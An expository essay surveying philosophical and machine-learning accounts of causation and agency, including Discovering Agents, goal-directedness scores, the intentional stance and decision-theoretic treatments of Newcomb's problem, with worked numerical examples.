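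Others derive the same asymmetry with less weight on the agent. Ismael, in *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation*, argues that it is objective and that, given the thermodynamic gradient and an interventionist account of causation, influence spreads into the future and not the past. Price, in *The practical arrow*, replies to related work of hers that physics lets us predict the consequences of our actions, but that explaining why we can't affect the past also requires our own orientation in time as agents. His example of reversed agents doesn't settle whether this is right, because they live under a reversed gradient, which alone might explain why causation seems to them to run the other way. Fernandes, in *Deliberative Approach to Causation*, keeps deliberation in her account but ties causation to evidence and not directly to an agent's viewpoint. In her example, taking an umbrella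 causes Tamsin to stay dry if and only if her deciding to take it for that purpose is adequate grounds for believing that she will stay dry.

### Choosing the actions first

Woodward's conditions work well where people already know much about the causal routes. Elsewhere, it can be unclear what would count as an intervention on X. *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2024) gives the example of a country's gross national product. To identify a policy that changes national product and affects employment only through it, one would already have to know the causal graph, which the intervention was supposed to reveal.

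They picture a box with a row of dials and a row of knobs. If we can open the box and follow the wires, we may find that the third knob acts on the third dial. If we can't, we see only the dials move, and we can't tell whether a knob moved two of them separately or moved one that then moved the other. Opening the box doesn't always help, though. The hours a person spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else add up to 24, so an extra hour of exercise leaves an hour less for the rest. Whether the change is an intervention on exercise or on work seems to depend on what the person intended.

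Janzing and Garrido Mejia propose starting with a set of elementary actions and defining the graph from them. X causes Y, relative to the set, if every action in it either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or leaves X alone and changes that relation. An experiment with a ball track shows why some actions seem more elementary than others. A child places a ball on a slope, and two light barriers measure its speed further down. Replacing the child with an older one tends to raise the starting positions but doesn't change how speed depends on them. Moving the barriers changes that dependence but not the starting positions. To change the speeds while preserving how the starting position depends on the speed, someone would have to change both the child and the barriers and tune one change to the other.

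As with the gas in the cylinder, the direction of an arrow can depend on which actions are available. In one of Janzing and Garrido Mejia's examples, a bank customer has a savings account and a current account. Suppose Ada has 200 euros in savings and 300 in her current account. Three actions might be available to her:

| Action | Savings | Current account | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 200 | 300 | 500 |
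| Transfer 50 to savings | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Pay 50 into the current account | 200 | 350 | 550 |
| Pay 50 into savings | 250 | 300 | 550 |

Suppose first that money enters and leaves only through the current account, so the elementary actions are transfers between the two accounts and payments into or out of the current account. A transfer changes the savings but preserves the relation current = 500 − savings. A payment changes this relation, for example to current = 550 − savings, without changing the savings. Both types of action fit the definition with savings as X, so the graph is savings → current account.

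Now let money enter and leave only through savings. Transfers still preserve the total, but a payment doesn't change the current account; it changes how much is in savings for a given current balance. The graph is now current account → savings. Under the first graph, do(savings = 250) lowers the current account to 250, because the only elementary way to raise savings is a transfer. Under the second, the current account stays at 300, because a payment can raise savings on its own. The transfer is the same operation in both cases, but it is an intervention on savings in the first case and on the current account in the second, because the other available actions differ.

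If Ada can do all three things, as most customers can, neither direction fits. For instance, paying money into savings changes both the savings and their relation to the current account. Janzing and Garrido Mejia admit that this dependence on context looks paradoxical. In a longer chain of such variables, moving the point of entry from one end to the other reverses every arrow, which conflicts with the usual idea that each arrow stands for an independent mechanism in nature. They defend their approach by showing that the resulting graph stays consistent when further variables control the actions. If independent coin tosses decide which actions happen, LiNGAM, a standard algorithm for inferring causal directions from data, would also draw the arrow from savings to the current account in the first case.

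The paper describes causal direction as coming from the interface between a system and "an external agent", but coin tosses can replace this agent. Causal notions are harder to remove, because an action has to *change* a variable and the paper assumes that the state of the system does not influence which actions occur, much as M3 requires. The paper also leaves open what makes an action elementary. If an action is elementary because someone finds it easy to do, the definition again depends on a particular agent's abilities.

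### Agent, action or cause

Von Wright, like Menzies and Price, takes the agent as basic and explains causes by what an agent could bring about. In later work, Price still starts from the agent, but to explain why people have the concept of causation. Janzing and Garrido Mejia take a set of actions as basic and derive the causal graph from it. For Woodward, causation is basic, and agents are one source of interventions among many. The intervention variable I in his four conditions could be Ada's mother or a gust of wind.

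Only the agency theorists think that an agent is part of what a causal claim means, and even they have no reason to include one in the causal graph. Their agent is whoever uses the concept of a cause, not another cause of the umbrella being in the bag. Similarly, who goes on a list of foreigners depends on the writer's nationality, even though the writer isn't on the list.

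## Can agents be found in a causal model that has no agent node?

Because the umbrella model had no node for Ada's decision rule, it failed to predict that she would stop carrying a useless umbrella. Kenton and colleagues, in *Discovering Agents*, use this kind of change in a decision rule to find agents. They start with a system in which nobody has marked any variable as a decision, change what follows from each variable, and infer an agent wherever a rule changes in response. This is the adaptation test, which they apply to a system's whole policy, meaning all of its decision rules together.

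The idea goes back to Daniel Dennett, who held that reasons move agents. By this test, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

### A mouse on ice

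The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but because of ice it ends up where it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

The graph is move → position → cheese, where the last variable records whether the mouse gets the cheese. These are object-level variables, which describe what happens on a single occasion. Each also has exactly one mechanism variable as an extra parent. The mechanism variable for the position is the ice, with its probability of 0.75, and the one for the cheese is the placement, with its probability of 0.9. The one for the move is the mouse's decision rule, which here is either "go left" or "go right" because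 the mouse sees nothing before it moves.

A mouse that goes right can reach the cheese in two ways: it doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right, or it slips and the cheese is on the left. The probability is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it goes left, the probability is 0.3. Changing the ice or the placement can swap these values:

| Mouse ends up where it chose | Cheese is on the right | Value of going right | Value of going left |
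| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

In the third row, the mouse has to choose left to slip right. A mouse that learns of these changes will adjust its decision rule, so the modeller draws arrows to the decision rule from both the ice and the placement.

Arrows between mechanisms are unusual. Many researchers in machine learning assume that mechanisms are independent, so that changing one does not change the others. For example, altitude affects air temperature by the same physical law in a flat country and in a mountainous one. A decision rule breaks this assumption, and Kenton and colleagues warn that the assumption may not hold for data from systems that contain agents.

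The arrow from the placement to the decision rule represents influence that runs forwards in time, though it might also look like an effect influencing its own cause. In a bandit algorithm, for example, a program repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, and the payoff in the first round affects the rule by which it chooses in the second. If the modeller drops the first round's choice and payoff from the graph and merges the mechanisms of the two rounds, an arrow remains from the mechanism of the payoff to the choice rule. That arrow represents the first round's influence on the second.

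Repetition also lets an experimenter intervene on the two kinds of variable in different ways. The experimenter intervenes on the placement by moving the cheese in every round, so the mouse can learn about the change. An intervention on an object-level variable changes it in a single round, after the mouse has settled on a rule, so the mouse cannot adapt.

### Cutting a variable off from its effects

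The mouse wants the cheese for its own sake, but it cares about its position only because of the cheese. To capture this difference, Kenton and colleagues call some of the arrows between mechanisms terminal. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter has cut W off from its effects.
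- V's mechanism stops responding after the experimenter has cut V off from its effects.

The experimenter cuts a variable off by changing the mechanisms of the variables it directly affects so that they no longer depend on it. The agent can learn about this change.

The mouse's position affects only whether it gets the cheese. If the experimenter cuts this link by giving out cheese half the time wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to care how slippery the ice is, and its rule no longer depends on the ice. The arrow from the ice is therefore not terminal.

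The arrow from the cheese's placement to the mouse's rule meets both conditions. The first holds because getting the cheese has no further effects in the model to cut. To test the second, the experimenter can put the mouse on a sledge that always slides right. The mouse's choice then no longer affects where it goes, and its rule stops responding to the placement. The second condition excludes responses that don't depend on the consequences of the choice. If the mouse had turned left only because the new cheese holder on the right frightened it, it would still choose left on the sledge.

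With these definitions, the paper gives three procedures:

1. **From experiments to arrows.** Take two variables, W and V, and hold all the others fixed. Set W to different values and see whether the probabilities for V change. If they do, draw an arrow from W to V. Repeat this for every pair, including the mechanisms, and then check which arrows between mechanisms are terminal.
2. **From arrows to agents.** Wherever a terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, label V a decision and W a utility. Give one colour to all decisions and utilities that terminal arrows link together.
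3. **From agents back to arrows.** Start with a graph that already has decisions, utilities and colours. Add a mechanism for every variable, and draw an arrow to each decision rule from every mechanism that could affect which rule is best. Mark the arrow as terminal if it comes from one of the same agent's utilities and the decision can affect that utility by a path that avoids the agent's other utilities.

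In the mouse example, the second procedure labels the move a decision and the cheese a utility, and gives them the same colour. The position remains an ordinary variable. Only the shared colour represents the mouse in the finished graph. An agent is a connected group of decisions and utilities, and never appears as a node. The procedures can't add an agent node because they only label variables that someone already knows how to measure and set.

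An agent can also make several decisions. In another example from the paper, a program acts twice, and a human may override it each time. Both of the program's decisions serve the same utility, so they get the same colour and count as decisions by one agent.

### Five assumptions

Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two procedures together recover the correct graph. The proof starts from a system that really is a game between agents, and it relies on five assumptions:

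- The decisions and utilities fall into separate groups, one for each agent, and each group has at least one decision and one utility.
- Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent chooses the best rule it can, given the rules of the others.
- Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they don't switch between equally good rules for no reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
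- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The theorem depends heavily on the fourth assumption, which amounts to saying that only a decision would respond in the way the procedures test for. The theorem therefore shows that the procedures find the agents in a system that has agents, but not that whatever they find is an agent. Under weaker conditions, the second procedure still identifies a decision if the agent's rule can respond to some change the experimenter can make, but it may also label other things as decisions.

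The second assumption is demanding in another way, because a mouse that never notices that the cheese has moved fails the adaptation test even if it is hungry.

### One agent or two

The procedures can correct mistakes that are easy to make by hand. One of the paper's examples is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. The critic predicts how much reward each action would bring, and the actor uses these predictions to choose an action. The action changes the state of the world, which determines the reward. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the action it takes. The critic's utility is −(reward − prediction)², which is highest when the prediction is correct.

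If an experimenter changes how actions affect the state, the critic's best rule changes. The actor's rule also changes, but only because the critic's output does, so it stays the same if the critic's rule is held fixed. The actor and critic have different utilities, so they get different colours and count as two agents.

Drawing the critic as the only agent and the actor as a mechanical part leads to a plainly false conclusion, even though the choice seems reasonable. A standard analysis of that graph implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward. A coarser graph, which leaves out some of the variables, contains a single agent, and the analysis then gives the right answer. The same program can thus be one agent or two, depending on how much detail the modeller includes.

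Another example shows what a model without mechanism variables misses. An earlier proposal would have a recommender system maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than the user's actual clicks, so that it has no incentive to shift the user's opinions. But engineers usually build such models from past data on real people. If people began to react differently to what they see, the data would change, then the predictions, and then the system's decision rule. The recommender would be adapting to how its own recommendations influence people. The object-level graph is the same whether or not this happens, so only the arrows between mechanisms show it.

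The procedures fail when two agents want the same thing. In an assistance game, a human knows their own preferences and a robot has to infer them from what the human does. Each makes two decisions, and all four serve one utility. The second procedure therefore gives all four the same colour and identifies the human and the robot as a single agent. This breaks the first assumption, but the underlying cause is that the procedure groups decisions by shared utility, the same rule that correctly joined the two decisions of the program that a human can override. The paper suggests adding a condition called sufficient recall, which forbids loops in the arrows between one agent's decision rules.

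This loses information, because the coloured graph doesn't show which decisions were the robot's. But a label on each decision would restore that information, and the label wouldn't have to cause anything.

### Blueprints and thermometers

Which variables count as decisions also depends on which other variables the model includes. Suppose a blueprint determines how a factory builds a thermometer, and the thermometer determines whether the readings are correct. If the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and whether the readings are correct is a utility. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer is the decision. If it leaves out the readings instead, the blueprint is a decision and the thermometer is its utility.

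*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto et al., 2025) argues that this relativity affects every part of the concept of agency. It starts from a common view on which an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to that goal. The paper argues that an observer must make a choice before applying each of these four conditions, and it calls the four choices together a reference frame.

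Someone watching a person wield a stick may draw the agent's boundary around the person alone or include the stick. For the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on *Discovering Agents* and its choice of variables. Goals are too easy to find, because a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. So an observer needs another principle to decide which goals are meaningful.

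Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, in an argument they describe as purely philosophical, with no formal proof. "Arbitrary" seems too strong. All the models of the thermometer are compatible with the same facts, including that the designer would have drawn a different blueprint for a different temperature scale. They differ in which variable is called the "decision". Once someone has chosen the variables, experiments determine where the arrows go, and some choices of variables are better than others. For example, Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables whose values cover every possible outcome without overlapping. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive or explanatory power might guide the choice of frame.

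### Policies that no longer learn

Surprisingly, for many AI systems the training process passes the adaptation test but the trained policy fails it. After reinforcement learning, engineers usually freeze the policy, so that it stops learning. Suppose the mouse is a program that trained with the cheese mostly on the right, and its frozen rule is "go right". If someone now puts the cheese mostly on the left, the program will keep going right and get the cheese only 30% of the time, so the frozen policy fails. But if the cheese had been mostly on the left from the start, training would have produced the rule "go left", so the training process passes.

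Similarly, if a heater began to cool the room instead of heating it, an existing thermostat would keep switching it on in the cold. If its designers had known the heater would do this, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight rather than a defect, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

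The arrow from the placement to the decision rule looks the same in all these cases. It stands for whatever makes the rule respond when the effects change, whether that is a mouse's memory, a training algorithm or an engineer adjusting the rule by hand. The test can show that the rule adapts, but it can't identify what changes it.

It also concerns behaviour and not experience. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses it in this sense as the basis for a definition of "functional agency" in AI systems.

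### Agents as useful predictions

Other definitions depend on how well it works to treat a system as an agent. They go back to Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what a thing will do by assuming it acts rationally on its beliefs and desires. The alternative is the physical stance, which means predicting its behavior from physics and what it is made of.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't help, because it wouldn't explain why the stone falls along a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For a program that plays a game, the intentional stance is far simpler. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board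 game Go, can play at a high level by reacting to the position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, which is far longer than "it wants to win".

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. A "device" maps its latest input to an action, while an "agent" pursues a goal and occasionally makes mistakes. Orseau and colleagues give each type of description a prior probability of 1/2, then use Bayes' rule to update on the system's behaviour.

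The test system is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When it goes straight to a balloon, its path is more than 900 times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. When it runs in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it is an agent falls to about 4 in a billion. On one path, it takes 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, but it is still classified as an agent because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. On another, it heads for one balloon and then turns towards a different one. It is classified as a device if the agent descriptions allow only one goal but as an agent if they allow the goal to change, so the result depends on which kinds of agent the observer has thought of.

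MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. They ask how much better someone could predict a decision by supposing that it serves a certain utility than by guessing at random. To avoid assuming that agents are perfect, they consider every level of competence, and for each level they use the most random policy that achieves it. The score is the average of

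log P(decision | best-fitting policy) − log P(decision | random choice)

In their version of the mouse example, there is no ice, and the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, where the mouse can see it. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best-fitting policy does the same, so the average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69. A mouse that always avoids it gets the same score, because its moves also depend on where the cheese is. If the mouse's moves can't affect whether it gets the cheese, the score is 0.

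In small experiments on a grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues found that the score fell towards 0 as they made a policy more random. It also fell when they made the goal easier to reach, from 37.8 with the smallest goal region to 18.9 with the largest, even though the policy was optimal each time. If many policies would do well, doing well is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing the goal. The score also depends heavily on which target is chosen. Any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if the target is its own actions.

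McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, start from a system's complete policy, which specifies how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. An observer then looks for an imaginary environment, with a hidden success signal, in which this policy would maximise the probability of succeeding at least once. This "teleo-environment" describes the goal and beliefs the observer attributes to the system, and need not resemble the system's real surroundings.

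Every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, if the system succeeds whatever it does, every policy is optimal. Having an interpretation therefore doesn't distinguish agents from other things. McGregor and colleagues accept this, since they treat the intentional stance as an option for the observer and not as a property of the system. The mathematics is in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

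The attributed beliefs can also change when the system learns nothing about the outcome of its actions. Suppose the mouse on the ice can't tell where it has slid or whether it has reached the cheese, and the cheese stays where it is for a second try. After the mouse goes right once, the probability that it has failed is 0.3. If it has failed, the probability that the cheese is on the right is 0.9 × 0.25 ÷ 0.3 = 0.75. An onlooker with no more information than the mouse would still put the probability that the cheese is on the right at 0.9. But a second try only matters if the first one failed, so a mouse that wants to succeed at least once can plan as if it had failed and use 0.75. McGregor and colleagues call this "value-laden filtering". They prove that an observer can always attribute beliefs that change in this way, at least if the system has no limits on its memory.

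Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, examine a system's internal states instead of comparing predictions. They check whether these states change as an agent's beliefs should, and whether the system's actions are the best ones given those beliefs.

These approaches need very different information. None of them adds a variable for the agent.

| Approach | What it needs | What it gives |
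| --- | --- | --- |
| *Discovering Agents* | Experiments on every variable and every mechanism | Coloured groups of decisions and utilities |
| Orseau and colleagues | A record of behaviour, a model of the environment, and lists of possible goals and devices | The probability that the system is an agent |
| MacDermott and colleagues | A decision, a target, the system's behaviour, and the ability to try other policies in its environment | A score of 0 or more |
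| McGregor and colleagues | The system's complete policy | Every combination of goal and beliefs that fits |
| Biehl and Virgo | The system's internal dynamics and a decision problem | Whether the two are consistent |

### Where the definitions disagree

The two accounts classify AlphaGo's policy network differently. Orseau and colleagues say it strongly invites the intentional stance, even though it only reacts. Under the adaptation test, it isn't an agent once training has ended, because it would keep playing for more territory even if someone changed the rules of Go so that the player with less territory won.

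The rock in the pipe causes the opposite problem. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues look only at what a system actually does, so something that is optimal by accident can pass for an agent. The score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* has the same weakness. Suppose the rock could have had any of ten sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe. If a modeller treats the size as a decision and a blocked pipe as the goal, the rock scores ln 10 ≈ 2.3, the maximum for ten options. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score covers only observed conditions. They suggest that testing behaviour under interventions, as in *Discovering Agents*, might separate true goals from spurious ones.

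They also object that *Discovering Agents*, which two of them helped to write, never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. In their version of the mouse example, the position of the cheese is an ordinary variable that the mouse sees. But it could also be called a mechanism variable, since it fixes how getting the cheese depends on the move. The procedures find an agent only if the position has that label, even though the causal model is essentially the same either way. The goal-directedness score doesn't depend on the label.

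Repeated rounds partly answer the question, because a change to a mechanism lasts across rounds and a change to an object-level variable doesn't. But the modeller still has to choose how long a round is compared with how long the cheese stays in place. If each move is a round and the cheese's position is set afresh each round, that position is an ordinary variable, and a frozen program that heads for the cheese it sees follows one unchanging rule. If each move is a round but the cheese stays in place for a whole day, the program's rule is "go left" on some days and "go right" on others, so it passes the adaptation test. The same choice arises for a language model with frozen weights whose prompt describes a change.

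## Where does decision theory place the agent in a causal graph?

A modeller who looks for agents studies a system from outside and asks which of its variables are decisions. In decision theory, the study of how to choose well given one's beliefs and aims, the chooser already knows that she has a decision to make. To work out how well things would go under each option, she must treat some variable in her model as the one she controls. Rival decision theories differ on which variable that is.

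### Newcomb's problem as a graph

The disagreement is clearest in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. Ada stands before a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that she would one-box, and 99% of its predictions are right.

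*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents this problem with mechanism variables. Ada's decision rule affects her act and, through the predictor's mechanism, the prediction. The act and the prediction both affect her payout. No arrow connects the act and the prediction, because the predictor has finished before Ada acts and doesn't control what she does. The two are correlated only because both depend on her rule. Suppose that Ada always follows her rule and that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whatever her rule is.

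Evidential decision theorists condition on the act, as the neighbour does when he sees Ada go out with her umbrella. If she one-boxes, she can expect 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. If she two-boxes, she can expect 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000.

Causal decision theorists intervene on the act in Newcomb's problem. This cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the act no longer carries information about the prediction. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000, whatever the probability that the million is there.

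Ada could also see herself as controlling her decision rule. Setting the rule to "one-box" changes the prediction as well as the act, and the expected amounts are again $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

| What Ada does in her model | One box | Two boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditions on her act | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Intervenes on her act | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |
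| Intervenes on her decision rule | $990,000 | $11,000 |

This matters even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. With accuracy q, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000q in the first and third rows, and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000(1 − q) + 1,000, so one-boxing is better when q is above 0.5005.

One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so rational. Two-boxers usually answer that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that nothing Ada does in front of the boxes can change their contents. David Lewis, a two-boxer, admitted that a one-boxer can consistently reject this answer.

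### Is a decision an intervention?

Evidential and causal decision theorists seem to disagree about what makes an option good. Meek and Glymour (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argue that much of this debate is misplaced and depends on the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about.

We can give Ada's act a regime indicator, I, that has no causes in the model. The indicator and her rule are independent causes of the act, so learning that the indicator made her one-box gives no information about her rule or the prediction. If Ada conditions on the indicator instead of on her act, she can maximise expected utility exactly as an evidential decision theorist does and still take both boxes. The two sides then disagree about whether a decision is an intervention, which is a matter of fact.

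Pearl holds that choosers should always see themselves as intervening. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, disagrees. Suppose the predictor couldn't possibly be wrong. If an intention Ada formed in front of the boxes could override her rule, the prediction could be wrong, so she can't be intervening. Stern thinks she should one-box. She still has a decision to make, because she doesn't yet know what she will do. An imperfect predictor doesn't guarantee that she is intervening either. If the predictor fails only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily, Ada has no control over its errors.

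She may also be unsure whether she is intervening. Stern imagines 100 people facing the boxes. Ten of them, without knowing it, have temporarily received free will that their past doesn't determine. If these ten account for all the predictor's errors, each of the 100 should be 10% confident that she is intervening. An obvious proposal is to weight the two calculations by this confidence. With Ada's 99% predictor, one-boxing is better by $979,000 if she isn't intervening and worse by $1,000 if she is. She should then two-box only if her confidence that she is intervening is above 979/980, or about 99.9%.

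Stern rejects this average because it leaves out why someone fails to intervene. In his example, Moriah wants yellowish skin for a Halloween costume. Iron deficiency causes yellowish skin and fatigue, and a weird obsession with Halloween causes yellowish skin and ostracism at school. Moriah's intention may well come from an obsession, but certainly not from iron deficiency. Using the average would still make the risk of fatigue a reason not to colour her skin.

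His solution builds on the theory in Stern (2017), *Interventionist decision theory*, a variant of Lewis's causal decision theory. The chooser lists the causal hypotheses K that she considers possible, each consisting of a graph and its probabilities, and calculates

U(x) = Σ P(K) × V(do(X = x), K)

where V is how much she values doing x if K is true. The generalised version replaces do(X = x) with the intention to do x, which is a variable in the model and may have causes there. Moriah can then include a possible arrow from the obsession to her intention and leave out any arrow from iron deficiency. Her intention may be evidence of ostracism, but it isn't evidence of fatigue.

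The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to treating acts as interventions. Robots face decisions, but almost nobody thinks they have the kind of free will that would put their choices outside the causal order. An act can also have outside causes that aren't choices. Suppose random electromagnetic fluctuations in Ada's muscles sometimes make her grab one box. The fluctuations are independent of her rule, as an intervention should be, but they are a poor guide to what she should choose. This seems right, and it means that the variable I, like any regime indicator, cannot represent the chooser.

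Interventions raise a different difficulty when the chooser has foreknowledge, meaning knowledge caused by a future event. Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* extends Meek and Glymour's proposal to such cases, including those with crystal balls and time travellers. According to Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* (2022), Hitchcock's and Stern's theories differ from orthodox causal decision theory only when the chooser has foreknowledge.

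Stern's *The Chances of Choices* gives one such case. An oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies do better if the cause is smoking than if it is a genetic condition. Suppose that one baby in ten has the condition, and that the condition and smoking each always make a baby underweight but nothing else does. Given the oracle's news, the probability that the baby has the condition is 1 if the woman doesn't smoke and 1/10 if she does. Treating her choice as an intervention doesn't remove this correlation, so she seems to have a reason to start smoking, although smoking can't change the baby's genes. Stern proposes that she update on an outside intervention that makes the baby underweight, rather than on the fact that it will be underweight. The probability of the condition is then 1/10 whether or not she smokes.

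### Can Ada predict her own choice?

In the umbrella model, the arrow from the weather to the umbrella had a factor, P(umbrella | weather). If someone deliberating can't assign probabilities to her own acts, she can't include such a factor in her model, and the act has no parents there. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, draws ordinary decision graphs this way. The chooser has beliefs about every variable except her acts, and the graph is what remains after an intervention cuts the arrows into those acts.

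Isaac Levi's slogan for this position is that deliberation crowds out prediction. He and Spohn both connect probabilities with bets. Suppose Ada expects 3 units of trouble if she takes her umbrella and 6 if she leaves it, and her neighbour offers her a ticket that pays 10 units if she leaves it. If she buys the ticket, she can leave the umbrella at home, which adds 3 units of trouble but earns her 10. She should therefore pay up to 7 for the ticket however likely she thought she was to leave the umbrella, so the price reflects how much she minds getting wet and not a prediction of what she will do.

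Wlodek Rabinowicz and James Joyce reply that a belief may exist even if bets can't measure it. Joyce adds that people couldn't make decisions without beliefs about what they are deciding to do. These beliefs are unusual because they are self-fulfilling. When Ada decides to take the umbrella, she comes to believe that she will take it, without needing to consult the neighbour's diary first.

Yang Liu and Huw Price regard much of this dispute as verbal. Joyce accepts that evidence about Ada's past doesn't dictate what she should believe about the choice she is now making, which is most of what Levi's side wanted to protect. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to call her state of mind a prediction.

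A ban on assigning probabilities to one's own acts wouldn't settle Newcomb's problem. The $990,000 figure depends on the probability of the prediction given the act, and Ada can get that from the predictor's record without estimating how likely she is to one-box. Levi used the ban against causal decision theory, because if Ada works out p from her own tendency to one-box, she is predicting her own choice. Joyce answers that causal decision theory doesn't force her to do this. In Newcomb's problem she doesn't have to, because two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

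Self-prediction also comes up, for a different reason, in *The Chances of Choices*, where Stern looks for gaps in Meek and Glymour's argument. Causally unconnected events can be correlated in someone's beliefs. In his example, one meteorologist gives a probability of 0.8 to rain in New Orleans and the same to bad air in Shanghai, while another gives each event 0.4. Someone who trusts them equally starts with a probability of 0.6 for bad air. If she then sees rain in New Orleans, the first meteorologist becomes twice as credible to her as the second, and her probability for bad air rises to 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.67.

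Ada's intervention could be evidence about the prediction in the same way, if she is uncertain how likely she is to choose each option. Stern considers two conditions on a genuine choice, either of which would prevent this. The options must all have the same objective probability, or the chooser must at least know their probabilities. Someone who knows these probabilities can hardly avoid having matching beliefs about her own acts. This defence of treating choices as interventions therefore seems to need the self-prediction that Levi rules out.

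The whole dispute concerns Ada's model while she is deliberating, and not her neighbour's model of the same act.

### Deciding before the act

Spohn was a two-boxer for decades, but in 2012 he argued that causal decision theorists should one-box. He uses the toxin puzzle to explain why. A scientist offers a woman $10,000 if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following noon. The toxin would make her sick for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks her intention at midnight, and if she has it, she is paid whether or not she then drinks. If she decides only at noon, the scan is over and she has no reason to drink. If she decides before midnight, her decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and the $10,000 easily outweighs a few hours of sickness.

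Spohn adds a decision node to the graph, separate from the act, to represent the combination of beliefs, desires and intention that causes the act. In Newcomb's problem, the philosopher Ellery Eells had supposed that some unknown factor influences the prediction and, separately, Ada's decision. Since Ada knows what she has decided, her act tells her nothing more about that factor, and she should two-box. Spohn proposes instead that the decision itself influences the prediction. The decision node then has arrows to both the act and the prediction, and the best decision is to one-box.

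Spohn makes the same distinction for smoking. If a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless, a person who wants to smoke should go ahead. But if the desire causes cancer directly, it is better not to have the desire, so a rational person won't have it and won't smoke. Spohn still considers this causal decision theory, because every arrow in the graph that includes the decision node is an ordinary causal one.

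The difficulty is that Ada starts to deliberate only after the predictor has finished. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and that deliberation reveals this commitment to her, much as people can believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. He concedes this may be the weak part of his account. His suggestion also moves the decision so far back that it looks like a standing decision rule, and his graph has essentially the same shape as the one in which Ada controls her rule.

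### Acts, rules and algorithms

Conditioning on an act and choosing a rule both favour one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. To distinguish them, MacDermott and colleagues use a version in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million if and only if it predicts that Ada will one-box *when she sees the million*. The causal graph now has an arrow from the prediction to her act, because she sees whether the million is there before she chooses.

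Suppose Ada sees the million. Whether she conditions on her act or intervenes on it, she already knows what the boxes contain, so taking both gives her $1,000 more. But people who reason this way rarely see a million, and they can expect only $11,000. A person whose rule is to take one box if the million is there and both otherwise can expect 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010. To arrive at this rule, Ada has to evaluate whole decision rules without conditioning on what she sees. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory that works this way "updateless".

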